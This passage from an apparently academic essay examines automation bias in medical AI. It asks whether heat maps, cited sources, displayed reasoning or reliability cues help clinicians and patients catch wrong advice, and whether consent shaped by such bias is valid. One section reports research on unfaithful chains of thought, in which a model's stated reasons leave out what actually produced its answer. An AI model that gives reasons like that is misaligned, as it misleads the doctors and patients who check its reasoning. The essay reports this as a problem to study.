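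Adults can decline to hear the risks of major surgery, but that differs from bargaining away an explanation of a credit score. The patient can change his mind, whereas the bank wants to hold the customer to her promise. Medical law does not clearly recognize a binding promise of that kind either, so the comparison gives little support to the objection that barring the promise is paternalistic. A customer who doesn't want an explanation can simply not ask for one. The promise only stops her from asking later, when she may have a reason to.

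The same reasoning applies to the printed clause in which new patients decline all explanations of automated tools. In the EU, a hospital could not rely on it to refuse a later request that the GDPR covers. The clause might still deter patients from asking, because those who remember signing it may believe they are no longer allowed to.

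## Automation bias and the effect of explanations on it

Relying on a doctor to check an AI system's advice makes a patient safer only if the doctor does check it. Automation bias makes doctors less likely to do so, and it can also affect people who consult a chatbot on their own. In experiments so far, explanations have done little to stop people from following wrong advice, though supporters of a right to an explanation often hope that explanations will expose bad recommendations. Some results suggest that explanations can make the problem worse.

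### Two errors and what causes them

Researchers divide automation bias errors into omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the system didn't flag, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice.

Suppose the man with prostate cancer takes a blood thinner that is missing from his health record, so the system doesn't warn that surgery would be riskier for him. If his doctor, who would normally have asked about his medicines, doesn't ask, she makes an omission error. If the record instead overstates the size of his tumour, and she passes on the recommendation without looking at the scan herself, she makes a commission error.

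The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence of both kinds of error in aviation and task monitoring, where the automated systems did not use AI. Experiments with medical AI usually test for commission errors, since researchers can plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it.

One cause of automation bias is that checking takes effort and rarely finds an error. If a system is right 95% of the time, a doctor who checks every output will find an error about once in twenty checks, and she may gradually stop looking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained automation bias as a problem of how people divide their attention. A busy person has less attention to spare for a task that a machine seems to be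 handling.

Misplaced trust is another cause of automation bias. In a randomized experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if they had a favourable attitude to AI, or if correcting it took extra effort. People's first experiences with a system also strongly influence how they treat it later, so they may keep trusting a system that starts well even after it begins to make mistakes.

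People also tend to anchor on the first suggestion they see. A doctor who reads an AI's recommendation for surgery before she opens the patient's record may look for reasons to operate and give too little weight to reasons not to.

The evidence on whether time pressure worsens automation bias is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert dropped a correct judgment because of wrong advice. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but these mistakes seemed to be more severe when the experts were in a hurry. In another 29 assessments, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake, so the advice introduced slightly more mistakes than it corrected.

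### Why agreement is not enough to show bias

A doctor who agrees with an AI system is not necessarily biased. When choosing between two treatments, a doctor who is right 80% of the time and a system that is right 92% of the time will agree in about 75 of 100 cases even if their mistakes are unrelated. A doctor might also follow the system every time because it has a better record.

To measure automation bias, researchers compare how accurate people are with no advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice. The drop in accuracy from no advice to wrong advice measures the harm done by wrong advice. Without a no-advice group, a low score after wrong advice might only mean that the cases were hard. Researchers also measure the gain from correct advice, because someone who ignores all advice shows no automation bias but gets no benefit from the system.

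Another method is to track individual decisions. People answer a question, see the advice, and can then change their answer. Researchers count how often people who were right switch to a wrong answer, and how often people who were wrong switch to a right one. This shows directly who changed their mind, but it may underestimate the bias in ordinary practice, because answering first makes people think about the case before they see the advice.

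Rates can also mislead if they count all decisions rather than only those where the advice was wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted wrong AI output in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the model was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the pathologists adopted 10% of its mistakes. The 0.2% figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how often the system will cause harm, while the 10% figure is more useful to a patient who wonders whether his doctor would catch a mistake.

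### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects radiologists from automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to categorize 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from what the researchers presented as an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which probably helped to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

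When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category for about 80% of mammograms. When it was wrong, that share fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The study did not test radiologists without AI, so the exact effect of the advice is uncertain, but differences of 37 to 60 percentage points are hard to attribute to difficult images.

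In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Their baseline accuracy, without AI, was 73.0%. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points.

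More recent experiments use language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers randomly chose half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

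Physicians who had error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning over six cases, and those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. If the errors affected scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. The course did not stop flawed advice from lowering the physicians' scores, but the trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that flawed advice was worse than no advice.

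Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence of automation bias in tasks with generative AI has accumulated, but that the size and persistence of the bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. This fits the wide range of results, from bias on 10% of the model's errors in lung pathology to bias on most of the planted errors in mammography. The experiments differ too much in other ways for anyone to rank the systems by how much bias they cause.

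Long-term use of AI could also make doctors worse at spotting its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues, who call for more research on such effects, cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they began using it. If the finding holds up, a doctor's skill when she starts using a system may not predict how well she can check it later.

### People without medical training

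*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. In the first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. One group worked alone. The other could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short rationale each time.

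People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who could consult a chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles for which it had the correct answer and 31.5% of those for which it had the wrong one. These figures include people who never opened the chat, and participants used it for only about half of the puzzles. When they used it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer without it. The 14-point drop compared with people working alone is a better measure of the harm.

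The group with access to the chatbot also rated its confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for the other group, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence were less likely to.

In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often (72%) as people with no time limit (75%). This matches the pathology result, in which time pressure did not make experts defer to wrong advice more often. In a third experiment, people were paid for correct answers and got feedback after each puzzle, but this didn't eliminate the effect.

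Still, based on the figures from the first experiment, access to the chatbot would have raised the average score as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. A person could therefore rely far too much on the system and still do better with it than without it.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) used a task closer to medical decisions than puzzles are. The researchers took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on an online health service and had an older language model answer them too. Four physicians judged 56% of the AI's answers to be highly accurate and the rest less so. In one experiment, 96 members of the public read a mix of doctors' answers, highly accurate AI answers and less accurate AI answers, without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written each one.

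Participants considered 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the less accurate ones, and 81% of the doctors' answers. They rated their tendency to follow the advice at 3.85 out of 5 for the less accurate AI answers and 3.68 for the doctors', a difference that was not statistically significant. So they apparently could not tell bad AI answers from good medical advice. But this isn't automation bias in the strict sense, because they didn't know which answers came from AI. They also rated the AI's answers as easier to understand, which may be why they preferred them.

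These participants only imagined being patients, so nobody's health depended on their decisions. Real patients may be more careful, or fear may make them more inclined to trust a reassuring answer. How people encounter the advice also matters. Steven Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that showing someone a ready-made AI answer is different from letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant. Dratsch and Jabbour showed clinicians the output, as many hospital systems do, whereas someone with a chatbot at home chooses to ask.

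### Refusing good advice

Some people make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. A doctor with this tendency would catch some of a system's errors but also dismiss some correct warnings. Anyone trying to reduce automation bias has to check that they are not just making people ignore AI.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both mistakes in the same experiment. Forty-six physicians in dermatology first answered multiple-choice questions on their own. They then saw answers and cited sources from CORA, a system that searches medical documents before a language model answers, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

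Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they were right at first and CORA was wrong. They failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where they were wrong at first and CORA was right. Both failure rates were about 35%, but because CORA was right in most of these disagreements, physicians made more errors by resisting its advice than by deferring to it.

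Not all of this resistance was aversion to AI, since a physician may reject correct advice because of a mistake about the case. A better test of aversion is to change only the label on the advice. In another experiment in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, participants found accurate AI answers more trustworthy when the researchers attributed them to a doctor than when they attributed them to an AI or to a doctor assisted by AI. The label made little difference to most other ratings, so any aversion was limited.

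Doctors sometimes have good reasons to be sceptical of AI recommendations. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians often distrusted language models because the models did not show how they had gathered the evidence for a diagnosis. In one case, a model suggested giving a large volume of fluid to a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, which could dangerously strain the heart.

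Too much distrust could explain why giving doctors a strong model doesn't always help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 did not do significantly better at diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. The physicians with GPT-4 may have dismissed its good suggestions or asked it the wrong questions. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second, which suggests that an early AI suggestion need not do more harm than good, despite the risk of anchoring. However, the doctors and the AI together were still not clearly better than the AI alone.

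### Whether explanations expose bad advice

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such transparency would help clinicians catch errors. Half of the participants saw chest X-rays with heat maps marking the areas that had most influenced the model. With the standard model, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline with heat maps and 2.9 points without them. With the biased model, it fell by 9.1 points with heat maps and 11.3 points without them.

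The estimated improvement with the biased model was 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The data were consistent with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heat maps might therefore help a little, but they fell far short of offsetting the harm the model caused.

This is striking because the heat maps often revealed the bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. A heat map shows where a model found something, but the clinician has to work out what it found and whether that makes sense. If she assumes the model reads X-rays better than she does, she may take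 an odd heat map as a sign that she has missed something.

Explanations can also add little when the advice is mostly good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

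The review also covers research on which explanations people like. In an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts, counterfactual explanations did better than two other kinds on understanding, trust and satisfaction. These explanations show how an image would have to change for the system to give a different result. In another study, 97 clinicians rated one type of heat map as highly understandable and trustworthy. But the clinicians in Jabbour's study made serious mistakes even with heat maps, so a good rating doesn't mean that an explanation helps people recognize wrong advice. A good rating could even be a bad sign if people come to trust the system more without getting better at judging it.

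These findings come mostly from studies that used images. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias, so there is little solid evidence even for images.

### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

Language models can cite sources, which seems more useful than a heat map because a doctor can read them. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians in their study to judge whether each source that CORA cited supported its answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians judged that at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

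The physicians used this information, which helped them when CORA was right but hurt them when it was wrong. Those who had started with a wrong answer switched to CORA's correct one 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34.0% of the time if they didn't. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA's answer, and in 2 of 25 cases if they didn't.

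The physicians reasonably put more trust in answers with apparent support, since these were more often correct. But a wrong answer with a convincing source looks the same as a right one. A patient would presumably find it even harder to tell them apart, though the experiment included only physicians.

The researchers did not randomly assign supportive sources, so the results don't prove that the sources changed anyone's mind. A physician who already found CORA's wrong answer persuasive might have read its sources more generously. CORA was also wrong in only a few cases, so a handful of different decisions would have changed the percentages considerably. A stronger test would give physicians the same wrong answers and randomize whether sources were included.

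### Reasoning on display

Many chatbots now show a "chain of thought", the written steps a model produces before its final answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that these steps make the model appear to reason, and that people can mistake them for evidence that it understands the problem. If people also believe that AI is more intelligent or objective than they are, they have a motive to defer to it. The paper doesn't claim that displayed reasoning always increases deference, and it offers an argument rather than a new experiment.

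Xu and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation, including some from language models, on diagnoses of skin conditions. With these explanations, lay people showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. A physician can compare the stated reasons with what she knows about skin disease, but a lay person often has to judge them by how sensible they sound.

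But expertise doesn't always protect doctors. The paper describes another study in which some participants saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". It also cites evidence that people may trust an answer more just because it seems to come with an explanation, even when its content is random.

The paper recommends discouraging people from asking models for reasons. That goes too far for people who want to understand a medical choice. If a chatbot tells a patient that surgery carries a risk of incontinence, he can look this up or ask his doctor, even if the risk played no part in how the model reached its recommendation. Stated reasons can be useful as medical claims to check, but they are a poor basis for deciding how far to trust the system.

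### Reasons that leave out what drove the answer

A model's stated reasons are unfaithful if they don't reflect what produced its answer. Researchers can look for this by changing one detail in a question. For example, they might add that a senior doctor favours surgery. If the model then switches its recommendation from surveillance to surgery but gives only the size of the tumour as its reason, it has left out the doctor's opinion, which caused the switch.

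*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* notes that studies have found chains of thought are not always faithful. Users often don't see the full chain, because the product hides it or shows a summary written by a smaller model. Looking inside the model is not yet a reliable alternative. Bengio and colleagues report that techniques for doing so rely on major simplifications and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

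An unfaithful explanation can make a doctor's checking useless. If the man's doctor reads that the model recommended surgery because of the size of his tumour, she will look at the scan, confirm the size and feel more confident in the recommendation. But she will not have examined the senior doctor's opinion, which actually decided it. She would have been better off knowing that she had no explanation, because she might then have considered the whole case.

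Making explanations more faithful to the model would not solve the problem by itself. Jabbour's heat maps accurately showed that the biased model was relying on signs of age, and clinicians still followed it. An explanation protects people only if it reveals the model's flaw and they recognize it as a flaw and are willing to overrule the model because of it.

### Telling people when to be careful

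Since explanations have worked poorly, researchers have also tried telling people how reliable the advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

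This is encouraging because the physicians only needed a sign of which recommendations to examine more closely, not an explanation of why ChatGPT had made them. But the trial combined two measures, a general accuracy figure and a traffic light, so it doesn't show which one made the difference.

The traffic light may also work less well in practice. It showed the average rating from three other language models, which were probably good at spotting errors that researchers had planted. If ChatGPT made a mistake of its own, the other models might make the same mistake, and the light would be green. Doctors who had learned to rely on the light could then be less careful than if they had never had it.

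Bengio and colleagues mention other possible remedies, such as making people more accountable for their decisions, getting them to think slowly before they accept a suggestion, and running "reliance drills" that test whether staff would notice a mistake. People often use AI because it saves effort, so remedies that require more effort may be unpopular and could take away some of the benefit.

Patients need different help, since most cannot examine a recommendation as a doctor can. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) suggests telling them what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform poorly, and what the alternatives are. Hospitals could then check whether patients can answer questions about these points. Technical detail may backfire, because patients who feel overwhelmed tend to defer to their doctor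 instead of engaging with the explanation.

Deferring to the doctor helps only if the doctor has formed her own judgment. Ankolekar points out that a clinician who has already deferred to a system may give the patient an explanation that reflects the system's conclusion instead of an independent assessment. The man with prostate cancer could ask his doctor why she recommends surgery and get a clear, sincere answer that she formed after seeing the system's output. He could not easily tell that she had not reached that view independently.

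## Whether acceptance shaped by automation bias is valid consent

A patient may agree to surgery because his doctor adopted an AI system's output without checking it, or because he assumed that a computer would be right. Either way, automation bias contributed to his agreement. Whether that agreement is valid consent has to depend on what he believed, what influenced him and what he thought he was agreeing to. It can't depend on how good the advice turns out to be, because the surgeon needs permission before anyone knows that.

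*Biases and Heuristics in Decision Making and Their Impact on Autonomy* (2016) analyses how biases affect understanding, intentionality, freedom from alienating or controlling influence, and the match between people's preferences and their actual choices. Automation bias does not affect intentionality, because a man who follows a computer's advice to have surgery still intends to have it, but it could impair any of the others. Levy (2012), in *Forced to be free?*, argues that biases worsen patients' decisions and so make it harder for them to pursue their most important goals by giving informed consent. But people have a right to make poor decisions, so showing that a bias made a decision worse is not enough to show that the consent was invalid.

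### Believing the system is better than it is

Consent requires understanding, and automation bias can lead a person to overestimate a system's accuracy. Someone who thinks the system is almost never wrong has misunderstood one of the risks they are taking.

James Stacey Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, gives an example of how such a mistake might matter. (He is not the Taylor who doubts that there is a right to an explanation.) A woman whose religion forbids cutting the skin agrees to a lung biopsy, wrongly believing that it only involves a tube down her throat. On Taylor's account, she acted autonomously because nobody else directed her decision, but she did not consent to an incision. The incision was a "deal-breaker", a fact that would have made a decisive difference to her. Faden and Beauchamp would say instead that her false belief made the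 act itself less autonomous, but on either account the doctor did not get the permission he needed.

It is less clear whether a system's error rate can be a deal-breaker in this sense. Taylor thinks facts about a thing's history can be deal-breakers. In an example from Dougherty, Courtney refuses to store anything that belonged to a dictator, but agrees to store some antique skis without knowing that Stalin owned them. Taylor thinks she has not consented to store them. But Taylor does not think that ignorance of a better alternative prevents consent, so someone who agrees to date Jill without knowing that Jack was available has still consented to date Jill.

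The error rate resembles both cases. Like the identity of the skis' former owner, it is a fact about where the recommendation came from, but it matters to the man mainly because surveillance might have been better for him. If his mistake about the error rate counts only as ignorance of an alternative, his consent would be valid however badly he misjudged the system. That seems too lenient for medicine, where doctors have to explain the alternatives so that patients can compare them.

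A more workable test is whether he would have decided differently without the mistake. Suppose he would accept the side effects of surgery only if he were at least 80% sure that surgery was right for him. He believes the system's recommendation is 98% likely to be right, and the true figure is 85%. He is wrong by 13 points, but he would make the same decision if he knew. Now suppose he believes 82% and the true figure is 78%. He is wrong by only 4 points, but the mistake is material because he would have refused surgery if he had known the true figure.

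He also needs to know how often the system is wrong when it recommends surgery. Suppose that, of 100 men like him, 20 would do better with surgery and 80 with surveillance, and that the system chooses correctly for 90% of each group. It recommends surgery to 18 of the 20 and, wrongly, to 8 of the 80. The system is right 90% of the time overall, but 8 of its 26 recommendations for surgery, or about 31%, are wrong. If the doctor tells him only that the system is right 90% of the time, he will agree to surgery because of a material error, even though what she said was true. The same thing can happen whenever the recommended treatment suits only a minority of patients.

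Being wrong about how good the system is may be more serious than not knowing. *Informed Consent* reports a view, defended by Keren and Lev, that consent can remain valid if patients know that they understand poorly and withhold judgment. A man who says "I have no idea how reliable this thing is, but I'll go along with it" is at least aware of his ignorance. Automation bias tends to hide that ignorance from people, as it apparently did for the puzzle-solvers who became more confident with a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

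### Whether a bias can control anyone

Consent must also be voluntary. Faden and Beauchamp place influences on a spectrum of control, with persuasion at one end, coercion at the other and manipulation across the whole range. In *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, Mandava and Millum (2013) point out that Faden and Beauchamp give no criteria for telling which manipulations are too controlling, and that they define manipulation as intentional. By this definition, nobody has manipulated a person who trusts computers too much because of their own habits of mind.

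When no manipulator is involved, automation bias seems more like a mistake about reliability than a loss of control. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, allows that internal impediments such as addiction may undermine voluntariness. But an addict may be unable to stop even when he wants to, whereas someone with automation bias usually could check the output but doesn't see the need. The bias is still harder to overcome than this contrast suggests, since payment and feedback did not remove it in the puzzle experiments.

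The case changes if a designer exploits the bias. A company might test its health app, find that patients accept more recommendations when each one comes with a "verified" badge and a warm, unhesitating voice, and add both for that reason. In Mandava and Millum's article, a colleague gives similar advice to Dr. Khan, a fictional researcher who is struggling to recruit patients for a trial. The colleague tells him to wear his white coat and stethoscope, sit behind his desk, and make patients wait, because they don't like to say no to doctors.

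Mandava and Millum hold that all manipulation disrespects autonomy but only deception invalidates consent. So a badge on an AI's output would invalidate a patient's consent if it made her falsely believe that somebody had checked the output. The AI's voice probably would not, even if it moved her in a way she would reject on reflection, because she would still know what she was agreeing to and could still refuse.

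Kiener's test is stricter in some cases. Consent is invalid if the person who obtains it could not justify the influence to the person who gives it. In one example, Alan tells the public that everyone should volunteer for medical research but has never volunteered himself. A researcher, Carl, ambushes him on live television by asking him to join a trial. Alan sees what Carl is doing and is experienced enough to dodge the question, but he agrees. Kiener thinks his consent is invalid because researchers have a duty not to sabotage the decisions of the people they recruit.

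In another example, Betty refuses to believe that she has cervical cancer, partly because she feels well and partly because she distrusts her black doctor. The medical team sends a white nurse from her religious community, whom she considers almost infallible, to tell her to take the evidence seriously. Betty then looks at the evidence and agrees to surgery because of it. The team exploited a bias without telling her, but Kiener considers her consent valid because the influence helped her to decide for herself. Kiener concedes that her consent might have been invalid if she had thought the nurse required it and had obeyed without deliberating.

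The app's voice looks more like Carl's ambush than the nurse's visit, since it raises acceptance without helping anyone to assess the advice. But Kiener's test concerns the person who receives the consent, here the surgeon, who may know nothing about the voice. A case from Taylor fits better. Jenny lies to a man about Jack's availability, and he agrees to date Jill. His consent is genuine but not autonomous, because Jenny directed his decision. By analogy, the surgeon would have the patient's consent, but the patient would have a serious complaint against the company. A surgeon who found out about the voice before the operation should ask for the patient's consent again.

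Warning patients about such designs may not be enough. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue this about social robots, which imitate human expressions and gestures. They think these designs trigger instincts that people may be unable to resist even when they know how the machine works. One such robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script that drew on their cultural background. The paper also reports that robots in the room affect people more strongly than characters on a screen, so its argument is weaker for chatbots.

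### Accepting a judgment that nobody made

Suppose the man's doctor reads the system's output and tells him "I recommend surgery" without considering surveillance herself. He thinks he is accepting her professional judgment, but she hasn't made one. He understands the operation, so the surgeon will not commit battery, but he may not have authorized it on the terms he believes he has.

Taylor asks whether someone who buys a forged Van Gogh drawing, believing it to be real, has consented to the purchase. The buyer gets exactly the sheet of paper he saw, yet it is natural to say this was not what he agreed to buy. A recommendation also gets much of its value from its source. If a patient would never have surgery on the word of software alone but unknowingly does so, he has agreed to something he would have turned down.

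Other patients would not mind, and some might prefer the software's advice to the doctor's. By this argument, then, consent is invalid only for patients who care that a doctor made the judgment, and the doctor usually can't tell who they are unless she tells patients what she did.

Her reasons for saying nothing also matter on Taylor's account. Taylor describes a patient who will not take any drug with sexual side effects and three doctors who might prescribe him one, and holds that only the doctor who lies takes control of the patient's decision. That doctor knows about the side effects and lies so that he will take the drug. The second believes that the drug has none. The third knows about them but gives him an incomplete list of side effects out of laziness, and would answer truthfully if he asked.

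The man's doctor might hide her use of the AI system because she expects him to refuse, or she might not bother to mention it. She might also have anchored on its output and sincerely believe the opinion is her own. In that case she has deceived nobody, but he may still lack information he considered essential. It is uncomfortable to say that his consent fails because of a bias she couldn't detect in herself. Millum and Bromwich avoid this result because they ask whether she withheld something she knew.

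The same problem can arise in versions A and B. The man knows that his doctor "consulted" the system, and he will probably assume she weighed its output against her own view, but she could use the same word if she had simply copied it.

### Whether the argument proves too much

The main objection is that other non-rational influences affect almost everyone's consent. Kiener notes that patients are less likely to accept an operation when told it has a 10% chance of failure than when told it has a 90% chance of success. *Challenging the Comparison in Montgomery Between Patients and ‘Consumers Exercising Choices’* describes patients who overestimate their risk of diseases that are often in the news, or who expect complications because two friends had them. Some have decided to have the treatment before they meet the doctor who is supposed to inform them. *Changing patient preferences toward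 better trial recruitment* reports that non-deliberative influences affect most decisions, including informed consent. Its example is an advertisement for a trial to help pregnant women quit smoking, which mentioned that over 2,000 future mothers had already visited the website.

Abernethy (2026), in *Choosing how to decide*, argues that a patient's consent to surgery can be valid even if it results largely from authority bias, the tendency to defer to people in authority, or from the doctor happening to mention surgery first. If such influences invalidated consent, surgeons would be operating without valid consent every day. Abernethy allows that the consent might not be valid if the doctor triggered the bias on purpose. Automation bias seems to be the same kind of deference, directed at a computer instead of a doctor, so it is hard to see why it should be more likely to invalidate consent.

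This shows that a bias alone can't invalidate consent. But there could still be a test that applies to every kind of trust and that most ordinary trust would pass. The test of material error may be one. Most patients overestimate their doctors somewhat, and most would still take their advice if they knew the truth. If a man chose surgery because he believed that his surgeon had never had a bad result, his consent would fail the test, and it doesn't seem absurd to call it defective.

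Another candidate is whether the person would endorse how he reached his decision. Taylor summarizes several such theories. For Harry Frankfurt, people act autonomously when they want to be moved by the desire that moves them. Gerald Dworkin's 1976 account also requires that the decision not result from manipulation, deception or the withholding of relevant information, and that the person not have given up independent thought beforehand. John Christman asks whether the person would have resisted acquiring the desire if he had paid attention to how he was acquiring it.

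Christman's question works well here. If someone tells the man that he trusted the recommendation because his doctor has treated him well for years, he will probably be content with that. If someone tells him that he trusted it because the screen showed 87.43% and two decimal places looked scientific, he may be embarrassed and want to reconsider.

But endorsement is a poor guide to whether a person's beliefs are true. Someone who thinks that computers don't make mistakes will endorse deferring to them, so automation bias can produce the endorsement as well as the acceptance. Taylor relies on this feature of the theories. Members of a Canadian health group campaign against paying blood plasma donors because of beliefs that Taylor considers false, and they could still count as autonomous under all of these theories. Requiring endorsement also demands too much of ordinary choices, an objection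 Beauchamp and Childress made with the example of shoppers buying snacks.

The error-rate test deals with the first problem by checking whether he would still accept the recommendation if he knew how often such recommendations were wrong. It is a version of the material-error test that a doctor can use, because she can tell him the figure and see whether he still accepts. His answer is much less reliable if she asks only after treatment, since a man who has become incontinent may sincerely believe that he would have refused. He might also dismiss the figure because of the bias that the test is meant to detect. For many systems, nobody has measured the error rate for patients like him.

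The test only determines whether the patient's consent is valid. A doctor who stayed silent could still have breached a duty to tell him, even if he would have agreed anyway.

### A policy of deferring and a lapse of attention

Two men accept the same recommendation without reading the explanation. The first decided months ago to follow the system whenever his doctor agrees with it, because it has a good record and he knows that statistics make him panic. The second nods because he is tired, but someone watching could not tell the difference between them.

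The first man's deference is easier to defend because he has thought about when to defer and when to stop. He still needs to revisit his reasons, which may no longer hold if the developers update the system or his doctor stops checking its output. If he resolved never to question a computer again, he would be giving up independent thought, which Dworkin's account rules out.

The second man's consent isn't necessarily invalid. If he understood the operation and would have agreed while wide awake, his tiredness made no difference to the outcome. The case would be different if he had mistaken the recommendation for an order, as Betty did in the version that Kiener finds doubtful, or hadn't noticed that he had a choice. Endorsement therefore seems better suited to judging how autonomous a decision was, while material error is the better test of whether a surgeon may operate.

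### Versions A, B and C

In version A, the man declined to hear why the system recommended surgery. This looks like a considered policy, but he might have declined because he assumed that a computer's advice needs no explanation. Automation bias would then have influenced his refusal as well as his acceptance. On reflection, he might endorse the first motive but not the second. His refusal didn't cover the system's error rate, so his doctor can tell him how often its recommendations for surgery are wrong and learn a lot from his response. If he still wants the operation, he passes the error-rate test, and any earlier overestimate of the system's accuracy was not material.

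In version B, the patient never thought to ask, so his silence could reflect a policy or a lapse. He may believe the system is excellent, or have no view at all. If the system is reliable enough for him, his mistake is not material and his consent to the surgery stands, although he might be less happy with how he reached it. The doctor can't infer any of this from the patient's silence, and the same sentence about the error rate would help here too.

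In version C, the man doesn't know about the system and mistakenly thinks he is accepting his doctor's judgment. Whether that mistake is material depends on how much she contributed and how much he cares. He can't have endorsed a process he didn't know about, and Dworkin's condition fails if she withheld something relevant. To apply the error-rate test, she would have to tell him that a system was used and how often it is wrong. Many men would probably still agree to surgery. But a man might accept the error rate and still object that he wanted a doctor to decide what to advise, so a low error rate doesn't settle version C, though it might settle the other two.

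### Procedures that might make deference valid

With **information on demand**, the doctor gives every patient a basic minimum, and the patient decides how much more to hear. This allows for patients wanting different amounts of information. *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (Smith and Ives, 2025) reports a pilot survey of 42 people, in which one clinician wrote that most patients wanted professionals to decide for them, with clear communication and a chance to ask questions. But people with automation bias, who most need the extra information, may be the least likely to ask for it, so the minimum would have to include the system's role and its error rate.

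In *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) propose a version of layered disclosure with teach-back that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The patient first hears one sentence saying that AI will assist the clinician and that a human remains responsible. A 30-second label then covers the system's purpose, its main limits and any groups for whom it works less well, with a link to more detail. Finally, in the teach-back, the patient explains in their own words what the AI adds and where its limits are.

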